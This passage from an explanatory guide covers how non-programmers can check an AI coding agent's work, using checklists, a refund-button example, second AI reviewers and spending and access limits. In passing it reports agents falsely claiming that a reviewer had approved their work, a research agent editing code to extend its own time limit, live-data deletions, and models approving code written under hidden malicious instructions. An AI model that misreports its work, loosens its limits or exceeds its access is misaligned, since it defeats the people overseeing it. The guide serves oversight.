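The instruction raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as many. The checklists made no statistically clear difference beyond that. Braz and colleagues write that people with the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

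People who missed the weak scrambling despite having a checklist most often blamed a lack of knowledge. One had decided during the review that MD5 was a good choice. Those who missed the password in the log more often blamed inattention, which a checklist should prevent. A few had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. It did help some people, including one reviewer who noticed the password only after an item prompted a second look at the log.

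Beginners might benefit more from checklists. *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists* (Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2021) points out that reviewing code can overload inexperienced students, and that a checklist can direct them to the important issues. But experiments with students have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) found no significant difference in efficiency between the two methods among 20 final-year students.

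*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026), a larger and more recent study, also found no clear benefit. It examined how first-semester programming students in Munich reviewed each other's homework. In each round, students received one of up to four kinds of support at random. The table covers the 566 reviews of exercises where automated tests could show whether a solution was right.

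| Support | Wrong solutions recognised | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 89 (33%) | 5 of 74 (7%) |
| Automated test results | 15 of 39 (38%) | 1 of 43 (2%) |
| Model solution | 36 of 121 (30%) | 10 of 95 (11%) |
| Checklist | 30 of 67 (45%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Chance could explain the differences between the groups. Even if the checklist did raise the detection rate from 33% to 45%, students with a checklist still accepted more than half of the wrong solutions. They also rated their confidence highly, at an average of 3.59 out of 4, compared with 3.70 for students with no support.

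The wording of the items may be part of the problem. One item for a program that checked book numbers (ISBNs) was "The ISBN validity checks are correct and cover all cases." A student who could judge this would have little need for the checklist. A more useful item would be "Change one digit of a valid ISBN and see whether the program rejects it", because it describes a test to run and the result to expect.

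In one exercise, Strickroth used tests of the program's behaviour to decide which solutions were wrong. Students who had the results of these tests still recognised only 40% of the wrong solutions. They may have skipped the results or thought the failures were minor. A checklist item therefore needs to state which answer means the reviewer should reject the work.

Students who downloaded the code, and so could run it, recognised 71% of wrong solutions, compared with 32% for the others. There were only 35 such reviews, and the students who downloaded the code were probably more careful anyway. But the result fits the experiment with silent defects, in which nearly everyone who repaired a defect had looked into a specific risk.

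Some evidence also supports using a checklist before the work is finished. Braz and colleagues cite a study of companies that invite outsiders to search their software for security flaws. The outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new flaw if the developers hadn't followed OWASP's checklist while writing the code. Developers who follow checklists may also be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

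### Does a fixed procedure help people find an agent's faults?

A procedure tells reviewers how to work through the evidence, as well as what to look for. The US Army developed the after-action review, in which a team discusses what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for judging AI agents. It has seven steps:

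1. A facilitator explains the setting in which the agent works.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer identifies what happened.
5. The reviewer describes why it happened.
6. The reviewer records what to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer draws lessons from all of them.

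The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft 2, then searched a diagram of its predictions for ten errors. One error was that the agent predicted two new soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although it had only one building that could produce them and each building produces one per round. A person who knows the rules can spot this without understanding how the agent works.

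All 65 people saw the same diagram. The 33 who used the procedure had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and answer questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. The other 32 could search in any order and answered fewer questions.

People who used the procedure found 23% of the ten errors on average, compared with 8% for the others. They reported about twice as many problems (13 compared with 6), and a larger share of their reports matched one of the ten errors (18% compared with 12%). They also spent more time, which may account for some of the improvement.

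Like the shop owner, these participants knew the subject but not the technology. However, the researchers had told them that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. The experiment therefore shows that a procedure can help people locate faults, but not that it helps them realise something is wrong. The agent was also a specialised game player, whereas today's coding agents use language models.

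Another approach is to train people on an AI's mistakes before they rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI gave advice that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its judgement. After ten reviews, 177 people did eight debugging exercises, in which they corrected the highlighting, stated whether the advice was right, and then saw the answer. The other 57 judged eight ordinary reviews instead. Everyone then judged ten more.

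The researchers hoped the exercise would produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Instead, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, when always following the AI would have scored 80%. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. The exercise seems to have made people more suspicious of the AI without helping them tell which advice was wrong. The AI was wrong in half of the exercises, which may have given them too low an opinion of it.

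Later experiments have tested related ideas on newer systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that showed ticked requirements and guided people through an agent's work, but it didn't help them catch more wrong answers. People in the experiment with silent defects may have benefited from learning which of their own solutions had failed, so feedback on a reviewer's own checking may be more useful than examples of an AI's mistakes.

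The shop owner can use the central questions of the after-action review without a facilitator. Counting the orders before and after a deletion already covers what should have happened and what did happen, so the owner only has to ask why the two differ.

### A checklist for code that hides its failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, offers a checklist made specifically for AI-written code. AIRA, short for AI-Induced Risk Audit, has 15 checks for code that keeps running and appears to work after something has failed. A scanning program carries out 13 of them. It looks for code that:

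- reports success after an important step has failed, or swallows error messages
- loses records of what it did, or starts up even though part of its preparation failed
- gives the same empty answer for "no orders" and "could not read the orders"
- relies on scattered fallbacks, or presents a degraded result as a normal one
- contains switches that turn off safeguards, or relaxes safety rules outside production
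- leaves background jobs unsupervised, or repeats an action without preventing duplicates
- makes decisions with settings that can give different results each time
- has tests for normal use but few for failures.

A person has to make the other two checks, which are whether different routes through the software follow the same rules and whether someone can trace each result to its source.

Each check has three possible answers. "Pass" means the code meets the requirement. "Fail" means it doesn't, and the reviewer records the file, the line and the problem. "Unknown" means nobody can tell without running the software or getting more information. Parris advises treating "unknown" as a failure in critical parts of a system until someone has checked. This is a good rule for non-specialists, who will often be unable to tell whether the code passes and may feel pressure to mark it as a pass anyway.

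Parris used the scanner to compare 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same programming languages. The AI files averaged 0.435 severe findings each, 1.8 times the human files' average of 0.242. The clearest difference was in error handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files had more problems with background jobs (96 compared with 80).

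These findings are suspicious patterns, some of which may be deliberate and harmless. The two sets may also have contained different kinds of software. The comparison therefore suggests that AI-written code more often contains patterns that can hide a failure, but not that it has 1.8 times as many defects. Parris did not test whether people who use the checklist catch more errors.

Someone has to read the code to decide whether a finding matters, so most of AIRA is for specialists. A non-specialist can still look in the product for signs of some of the same problems.

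| Problem in the code | What a non-specialist can try |
|---|---|
| It reports success after a failure | Disconnect while saving, then look for the record |
| It repeats an action without preventing duplicates | Press the button twice |
| Different routes follow different rules | Enter the same date by calendar and by keyboard |
| Nobody can trace a result to its source | Trace one figure on the sales page to the payment company's records |
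| It has few tests for failures | Ask for a plain-language list of tests and look for any that expect a refusal |

The third and fourth rows correspond to the two checks the scanner can't make. The shop owner can partly make them because they depend on knowing the business. But one successful trial doesn't prove that every route or figure is right.

### Who should fill in the list?

If the agent fills in the checklist, its ticks are claims that the owner still has to check, like the rest of the agent's summary. Zhang's study of real sessions found agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a false tick is a realistic possibility.

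A different AI may also pass too many checks. Parris asked an AI model to apply AIRA to three files. In two of them, the model passed every check that the scanner had failed, seven in one file and eight in the other. In the third, it passed two of the seven checks that the scanner had failed. The scanner could have been wrong about some of these, but the disagreement shows how much a checklist's results can depend on who completes it.

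The agent can still do much of the work, such as listing its changes or finding the page that shows the latest backup, but the owner should look at the original evidence before ticking the box. The payment company's record of a refund is better evidence than the agent's statement that the refund went through, and opening a page in a second browser is better than looking at the agent's screenshot.

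People who fill in the list themselves may also be too generous, because they want the work finished. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1% of agent-written changes to public software projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had run the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. However, the share of agent-written changes that developers accepted with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026.

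An owner who works alone can ask a friend to run some of the tests. The friend needs no technical knowledge to log in as Ben and try to open Anna's order, and has less reason than the owner to hope that the software passes.

### A checklist for accepting an agent's work

Nobody has tested the 13-item checklist below as a whole. It combines the errors and incidents described so far with practices that have some evidence behind them. The last column shows whether anyone has tested an item on non-specialists or it rests on reasoning alone. "Stop" means the owner should not continue until someone has resolved the problem. As in AIRA, the owner should treat "unknown" as a reason to stop.

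**Before the agent starts**

| Item | Error it targets | Evidence to demand | Stop if | Tested on non-specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down each rule and the right result for an example | Missing or guessed requirements | A page of rules and worked examples | The owner can't work out a result | No. Reasoned from experiments with programmers and teachers |
| 2. Find out where the agent will work | Changes to the live system instead of a copy | A made-up record on staging that doesn't appear on the live site | The record appears in both places | No. Reasoned from the Replit deletion |
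| 3. Find out what the agent's credentials allow | Deletions or payments beyond the task | The permissions page of the hosting or payment company | The agent can delete live data, or nobody knows | No. Reasoned from the PocketOS deletion |
| 4. Check the backup | Permanent loss of data | Its date and location, and a record restored from it | It is too old, is stored with the original or won't open | No. Reasoned from the PocketOS deletion |

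**While the agent is working**

| Item | Error it targets | Evidence to demand | Stop if | Tested on non-specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Read the plan and the agent's assumptions | Wrong guesses about the request | A list of assumptions and of everything the agent will change or delete | An assumption breaks a rule, or the plan includes an unexpected deletion | No. Technology company employees saw such assumptions in a new display and caught no more errors with it |
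| 6. Before an irreversible action, check its target | Changes to the wrong system or records | The system's name and the number of records, to compare with the owner's notes | Either one differs, or the owner can't tell | No. Reasoned |
| 7. After an error message, find out what the agent did next | Destructive repairs and skipped checks | The next part of the log, with an explanation from a separate chatbot | The agent deleted something, used a new credential or skipped a check | Partly. Chatbot explanations helped non-technical people explain failures they already knew about |

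**Before accepting the work**

| Item | Error it targets | Evidence to demand | Stop if | Tested on non-specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Try the examples from item 1 | Silent defects in the product's rules | The result in the product itself | Any result differs from the written one | Partly. A non-programmer working with a developer found errors by trying out an app |
| 9. Repeat the action, then make it fail | Duplicate payments and hidden failures | One record after two attempts, and an error message after a failure | There are two records, or a failure looks like a success | No. Reasoned |
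| 10. Try to open one account's data from another, and without logging in | Access rules that admit the wrong people | A refusal in the other browser | Any private data appears | No. Researchers tested the method with their own software |
| 11. Compare records with an outside source and with earlier counts | Invented data, wrong totals and lost records | The payment company's records, and counts from before the run | The owner can't explain a difference | No. Reasoned |
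| 12. Compare the tests and features with the earlier version | Deleted tests and unrequested changes | The number of tests before and after, and a reason for each change | A test is missing, or a change has no good reason | No. Reasoned |
| 13. Name the person who checked what the owner can't | Security flaws and exposed keys | That person's name and a note of what they examined | The product takes money or holds personal data, and no qualified person has looked at it | No. Reasoned |

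Items 5, 7 and 12 are the weakest because much of their evidence comes from the agent. Items 8 to 11 are stronger because the owner sees the result directly. Item 10 covers the flaw that US and Australian government agencies warned about in 2023.

The owner should add items for the risks of their own business. Beginners seem able to do this. Braz and colleagues report that Chong and colleagues studied checklist questions written by 394 students and found that the students could anticipate likely defects and write reasonably good checklists.

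A good test of the list would give non-programmers a set of products, some with deliberately added defects, and count both the defects they caught and the correct products they rejected. It would need three groups, one given no help, one given the full list, and one given only a short instruction about which risks to look for. Without the last group, researchers couldn't tell whether the list was better than the instruction that worked well for Braz and colleagues' reviewers.

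### Using the list to release a refund button

Suppose the shop owner wants to add the refund button. For item 1, the owner writes that refunds exclude postage and the value of any voucher, and that customers have 30 days to request one. In the owner's example, a customer buys a €50 jacket with a €10 voucher and €5 postage, so they pay €45 and should get €40 back. This tests both the postage rule and the voucher rule. A refund of €45 would suggest that the code included the postage, €50 that it ignored the voucher, and €55 that it did both.

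A made-up product added on staging doesn't appear in the live shop, so item 2 passes. Item 3 fails because the hosting company's website shows that the agent's credential can delete the live database. The owner stops and asks the hosting company for a credential that works only on staging. For item 4, the owner finds last night's backup in a separate account, restores it to a spare copy of the shop and sees yesterday's last order there.

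The agent's plan includes the assumption that the 30 days start on the day of delivery. The owner had meant the day of the order but hadn't written that down, so item 5 exposes a gap in the owner's rules. The owner corrects the rule and lets the agent start. Later, the agent asks for permission to change the order database. The name in the request matches the staging system in the owner's notes, and the change deletes no records, so the owner approves it under item 6. No error messages appear, so item 7 requires no action.

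The agent reports that the button is ready and all 12 tests pass. The owner tries the jacket order, and the refund comes to €45 because the code has included the postage. The agent fixes this, and the second attempt gives €40.

For item 9, the owner presses the button twice and finds only one refund in the payment company's test account. The owner then uses a test card that makes the refund fail. The shop still displays "Refund complete", though the payment company has no record of one. The owner has found, without reading code, the kind of hidden failure that AIRA checks for. After the agent repairs it, the owner repeats the jacket order and the double press in case the repair broke something.

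Ben's account can't open or refund Anna's order, and neither can a visitor who hasn't logged in. The refunds in the shop match those in the payment company's test account. For item 12, the agent lists a change to the postage calculator that nobody requested, and the owner has it reversed.

Under item 13, the owner still has to stop, because the shop takes money and holds customers' addresses, and no qualified person has looked at the new code. The owner leaves the button on staging and sends the completed list to a developer, who can then concentrate on what the owner couldn't test. For example, the shop might record a refund twice if the payment company sent the same confirmation twice.

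## Can a second AI do the checking?

The shop owner left the refund button on staging because no qualified person had reviewed its code. A developer costs money and may not be free for days, so the owner might turn to an AI reviewer, meaning a second AI system, or a second run of the same one, that checks an agent's work. Fawzy and colleagues report that non-developers already tend to leave the coding entirely to an AI, so having an AI review the code too is a small step.

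A review is certainly cheap. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that having an AI review a short program added 12 to 25 cents and between 30 and 75 seconds. The owner can arrange one in three ways:

- Ask the agent that wrote the code to check it, in the same conversation.
- Paste the code into a new conversation, with the same model or a different one.
- Give the reviewer a specification and tests along with the code.

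### The same agent, a fresh run or a different model

Models rate work more leniently when they have just produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. In one test, ratings from a new conversation put a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time, compared with 92% for ratings given later in the same conversation and 89% for ratings given in the same reply as the fix. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code written by following malicious instructions hidden in a project's files.

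Telling a model that it wrote the code did not by itself cause the bias. So the owner doesn't need to hide where the code came from, but should open a new conversation.

That alone doesn't produce a good reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) took 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, planted five errors in each, and compared several kinds of review.

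| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Objections that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, new conversation | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, a strong model from another company | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 24% | 34% |

Some of the unmatched objections may have concerned real faults that nobody planted, so the last column is a low estimate. Only the repeated review was clearly worse than the new conversation, and chance could explain GPT-5.4's lead. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. Still, telling an AI to "check it again" looks like a poor way to find errors.

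Two reviews together found more errors than one review did. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 43%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, not clearly worse than the mixed pair's result, so much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

Xiang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that model strength matters more than variety. They gave two models 116 programming problems. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and returned a final version.

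| Writer | Correct without review | After review by a fresh run of the same model | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed and edited Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked and repaired only three that didn't. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the results were no better than Claude's own unreviewed work. An owner who doesn't know which model is stronger should have the reviewer list problems without changing the code.

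Some evidence supports using a reviewer from another company. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three AI judges but was much less strict with its own work. It also ranked a model from the same company second, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth. But Grok 4.5 showed almost no bias towards itself, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that AI reviewers differed mainly in how strict they were overall.

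The choice of model seems to matter more than how elaborate the instructions are. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had a weaker and a stronger Claude model review files with 16 known faults, using either a long protocol or a one-sentence request. Counting only clear hits, the stronger model's detection rate was about 17 percentage points higher. The rate was six points lower with the protocol than with the single sentence, a difference that could be chance. The protocol did better in an earlier, smaller test, but that advantage disappeared when Kwon repeated the test.

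### Why two AIs can miss the same error

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a refund should equal the listed price. An AI reviewer that has learned from similar code may make the same assumption and approve the agent's code. This is called correlated error, where the author and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 30% will get past both, and the second review will catch nothing new.

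In practice, the errors that two models miss partly overlap. In Song's mixed pair, one review found 37% of the errors and the other found 43%. If their misses had been unrelated, the two reviews together would have found about 64%, but they found 57%. Song also cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike.

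People's errors differ from a model's more than another model's errors do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 416 people with two models on nearly 4,000 questions relevant to overseeing AI. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for the two models and 0.41 for a model and a group of people. In a small software example from Kwon's study, a quality-assurance engineer who was not an expert programmer noticed that one document broke off midway, had inconsistent formatting and contained unfilled placeholders. The AI reviewers missed all three problems, both originally and in a retest.

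New evidence can also help more than another model's opinion. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%.

### Errors that the code doesn't reveal

An AI reviewer is most likely to miss an error when the code contains no clue that it is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times without a specification.

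The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as getting leap years wrong, and Claude found every one in every run. The second used bugs that broke the conventions of particular professions. Claude always found three of them, including a flat tax rate where the rules required bands. It found a mistake about investors' shares in four runs out of five. It never found a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points, and in all five runs with that bug it raised an unrelated concern and declared the code correct.

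For the third experiment Zietsman used four reviewers and more obscure rules.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a household or business electricity bill is calculated | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft needs | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
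| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

The fuel code had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. In every run, Claude missed the error and stated the swapped values as the official rule. A reader who didn't know aviation would have taken this as confirmation that the code was correct.

Fifteen functions are too few to estimate how often AI reviewers miss bugs in general, and Zietsman chose them to test the theory. Amazon Q ran on a Claude model, so the four reviewers weren't fully independent. Every function had a bug, so the test couldn't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. But the range from 0% to 100% is a useful warning, because a shop's own rules, such as whether it refunds postage, are even more obscure than medical coding.

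A specification can supply such rules. Zietsman found this partly by accident, because the comments in the second experiment's code originally stated the correct rules. The reviewer could compare the code with the comments, so Zietsman had to remove them and start again. Zietsman also wrote tests for all 15 rules, and they caught every bug, though it helped that Zietsman already knew where the bugs were.

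Written rules can also cause false alarms. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen in which models often judged that correct code broke its written requirements, and more complex instructions made this worse. The owner should therefore have the agent turn the worked examples in the specification into automated tests. A test of whether the jacket refund comes to €40 gives the same result every time, however the reviewer interprets the refund rules.

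### A strict reviewer in an astrophysics laboratory

The most encouraging result comes from a system that combines a specification, tests and an AI reviewer. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes agents that write their own tools for analysing X-ray data. Each new tool must pass automatic checks that run its tests twice and look for signs of invented data. A model from a different company then compares the code with the specification and judges whether the tests are adequate.

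Zhou planted 65 defects, such as invented values, wrong formulas and tests that could not fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and the AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47, so the system caught 64. With the AI review switched off, 46 defects got through. Zhou also submitted 69 control changes with no planted defect. The automatic checks passed all of them, but the AI reviewer rejected 40.

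Zhou then tried eight models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most controls. Their verdicts sometimes changed when Zhou submitted the same work again.

These figures partly overstate the AI reviewer's ability, because eleven of the defects came from mistakes it had already objected to in earlier work. They also partly understate it, because most of its objections to the controls pointed to real weaknesses, usually in the tests, so many of the 40 rejections had some basis. The evaluation covered only one scientific toolkit, whose checks a specialist had built.

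### What false alarms cost the owner

Suppose the owner used the strictest reviewer on the earlier example of 100 jobs, 10 of them faulty, and it performed as it did for Zhou. It would catch nearly all the faulty jobs but also reject about 52 of the 90 correct ones, so about five in six of its rejections would be mistaken. A reviewer that caught defects at a rate of 31 in 47 would miss three or four of the faulty jobs.

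Zhou chose the strictest model because it caught the most defects, and accepted its false alarms. Each false alarm used up one of the coding agent's five attempts and required another review. In three of ten trials with one coding model, the agent ran out of attempts with an objection unresolved.

A programmer can read an objection and dismiss it if it's wrong, but an owner who can't do that has no good way to handle objections. Sending them all back to the agent risks breaking working code, ignoring them will eventually let a real error through, and asking a developer about each one removes most of the saving. The reviewer's severity labels help only a little. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies labelled 70% of their correct objections as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

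The owner can ask the reviewer how to test each objection in the shop, including which steps would show the problem and what would appear on the screen. If the reviewer objects that the code ignores vouchers, the owner can check by refunding one trial order. But the owner may not be able to test an objection about how the code stores passwords.

### Can AI critiques and debates help people judge?

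The owner could use an AI's arguments to reach their own verdict. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs should argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. Short debates didn't help people in 2022 experiments, but in a 2023 study, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise AI output, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

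In more recent experiments, people who had help from an AI were worse at catching that AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers with reasons, and had others work through subtasks that an AI had mostly filled in. On questions that the AI got wrong, groups of three people answered about 36% correctly without help and about 21% with it. The groups with help did better when the AI was right, so overall accuracy was nearly the same. On unsafe plans by agents, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other. The study compared groups but did not establish that the help caused these differences.

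The kind of help a second AI gives affects how well people catch errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check factual claims that an AI was unsure about. Search results and quotations improved their accuracy, but adding the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping once people had more practice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise found that AI-written explanations made people accept more answers and detect fewer errors. The owner should therefore ask for the payment record or the relevant line of the specification before reading the reviewer's opinion.

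Debate has shown more promise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser did not improve it. Guessing would give 50%, so people were still wrong very often. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and letting people discuss the question added nothing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19.

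These debates were about facts, not code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when the judge is an AI, a critic helps only if it has a usable advantage over what the judge can tell alone. An owner could ask one AI to argue for releasing the refund button and another to argue against it. The debate may well raise a risk worth testing, but the more persuasive argument could still be wrong.

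### What the person still has to decide

Zietsman points out that software can follow its specification exactly and still not do what its users need. A reviewer can notice that the 30-day rule has no starting date, but only the owner can choose one.

The user should decide which risks are acceptable. For example, an AI reviewer might report that a failure could lose up to a day of a shop's orders. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many orders the shop takes and whether the owner could reconstruct them from emails. Asking "Is this safe to release?" leaves that decision to the AI, so it is better to ask "What could go wrong, and who would it affect?"

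People tend to ignore disagreement between AI reviewers, though it could help them recognise errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed AI advice more when they could see that its image-based and other assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because the majority may share a mistake. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that one dissenting AI on a panel eased the pressure to conform but didn't necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

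When two AI reviewers disagree, the owner can ask each what it assumed. If one assumed that refunds include postage and the other that they don't, the owner's refund rule settles it. If they disagree about what the button does, the owner can press it on staging. If only the code can show who is right, such as on whether a stranger could extract customers' addresses, a third AI's vote won't settle it, and the button should stay on staging until someone who can read the code has checked it.

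## What must be settled before the agent starts, and when is a specialist needed?

A reviewer who uses tests, a checklist and an AI reviewer will still miss some errors. The harm from a missed error depends largely on the limits set before the agent started. If the agent can't reach the live database and deletes something by mistake, the shop owner loses an afternoon of work on staging but none of the shop's orders.

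A limit works only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe a scientific research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Users could limit how long an experiment ran, but when experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An instruction such as "spend no more than €20" is weaker still, because nothing enforces it. If the hosting company cuts off the service at €20, the limit holds whatever the agent does.

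### Six limits on the damage

| Limit | What the owner can confirm alone | What a provider or specialist must set up |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the task needs | The hosting company's website lists what the agent's credential allows | A credential that can't delete live data, send payments or create new credentials |
| A separate staging copy | Staging contains no real customers, and changes there don't appear in the live shop | A separate database, a test payment account and a block on emails to customers |
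| Backups the agent can't reach | The backup account has its own password, which the agent's computer doesn't store, and a trial restore contains recent orders | Automatic copies to that account, and storage that refuses deletions for a fixed period |
| Spending caps | The setting stops the service and doesn't just send an alert | A cap on hosting costs, and another on refunds at the payment company |
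| Staged release | One trial customer can see the new button and another can't | A switch that shows the button only to chosen customers |
| A tested way back | After a trial return to the old version on staging, the shop works and still has its latest order | A saved earlier version and a procedure for returning to it |

If the owner doesn't understand the list of permissions, they can ask the hosting company in writing, "Can this credential delete the database or its backups?" Narrow access also protects against human mistakes, such as the one Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage.

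A staging copy can create a new risk of leaking customer data. The easiest way to make one is to duplicate the live shop, including its customer records, and a leak from that copy does as much harm as a leak from the live shop. The owner can check whether the copy contains real records by searching it for a few regular customers' names.

Spending caps have a drawback too, because a cap that stops the service may close the shop during a sale. An alert avoids this, but it doesn't help if the owner is asleep. The owner might set a high cap on hosting and a low one on refunds, because a mistaken refund sends money to other people.

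Staged release limits how many customers a fault can affect, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If the code gets one refund in 200 wrong and the first group of customers receives 20 refunds, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will be wrong. It would take about 600 refunds to raise that chance to 95%, and somebody would still have to notice the error.

Going back to an earlier version can also leave damage in place or add to it. Restoring the old code doesn't retrieve money that the new code has already refunded, and restoring last night's database erases today's orders, so the trial on staging should include an order placed after the new version was installed. The owner should also decide beforehand what would trigger going back, such as refunds that don't match the payment company's records.

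### A rule for calling a specialist

The owner can decide whether to get help by answering four questions before the agent starts:

1. Could anyone undo the worst likely mistake? If not, a specialist should set up the limits first.
2. Does the work involve payments or sensitive data? If so, a specialist should examine it before release.
3. Would the reviewer recognise a wrong result? If not, somebody who would should check it before anyone relies on it.
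4. How many people could a mistake affect? If it could affect anyone besides the reviewer, "not sure" is a reason to get help on any of the first three questions. The number also determines how much help is worth paying for. A dozen colleagues may justify an hour of somebody's time, while thousands of customers justify a proper security test.

Unlike a deletion, which a backup can reverse, a leak counts as permanent under the first question, because nobody can take back a list of addresses that a stranger has copied. The second question applies even if the owner's tests all pass, because those tests can't rule out security flaws. The rule is a judgement based on the incidents and detection rates described earlier, and nobody has tested it.

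| Question | Personal web page | Internal sales report | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the worst likely mistake? | Yes, by restoring the old page | Yes, until somebody acts on a wrong figure | No, if data leaks |
| Payments or sensitive data? | No | Only if it includes something like staff pay | Yes |
| Would the reviewer recognise a wrong result? | Yes, by looking | Only a large error | Often not |
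| People affected | The owner and a few visitors | A dozen colleagues | Every customer |
| Who should help? | Nobody | Somebody who knows the figures | A developer, before the agent starts and again before release |

Small changes to a task can change the answer. The web page needs more care if it gains a contact form that stores visitors' messages, or if the agent would use a hosting account that also contains the shop.

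The right specialist for the sales report is probably an accountant, who should check it before a manager uses it to order 2,000 jackets. The agent should work from a copy of the sales data so that it can't alter the original.

With the customer database, the owner still has to test the shop's own rules, which the developer doesn't know. The developer will be more useful if the owner asks specific questions, such as "Can one customer read another's orders?", instead of asking for a general look over the code. Even skilled programmers miss silent defects, so the limits should stay on after the review.

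### Who reviews the work in a large company?

A company can require approval of the result from someone more senior than the person who used the AI. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had begun doing this. According to The Decoder's summary, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change.

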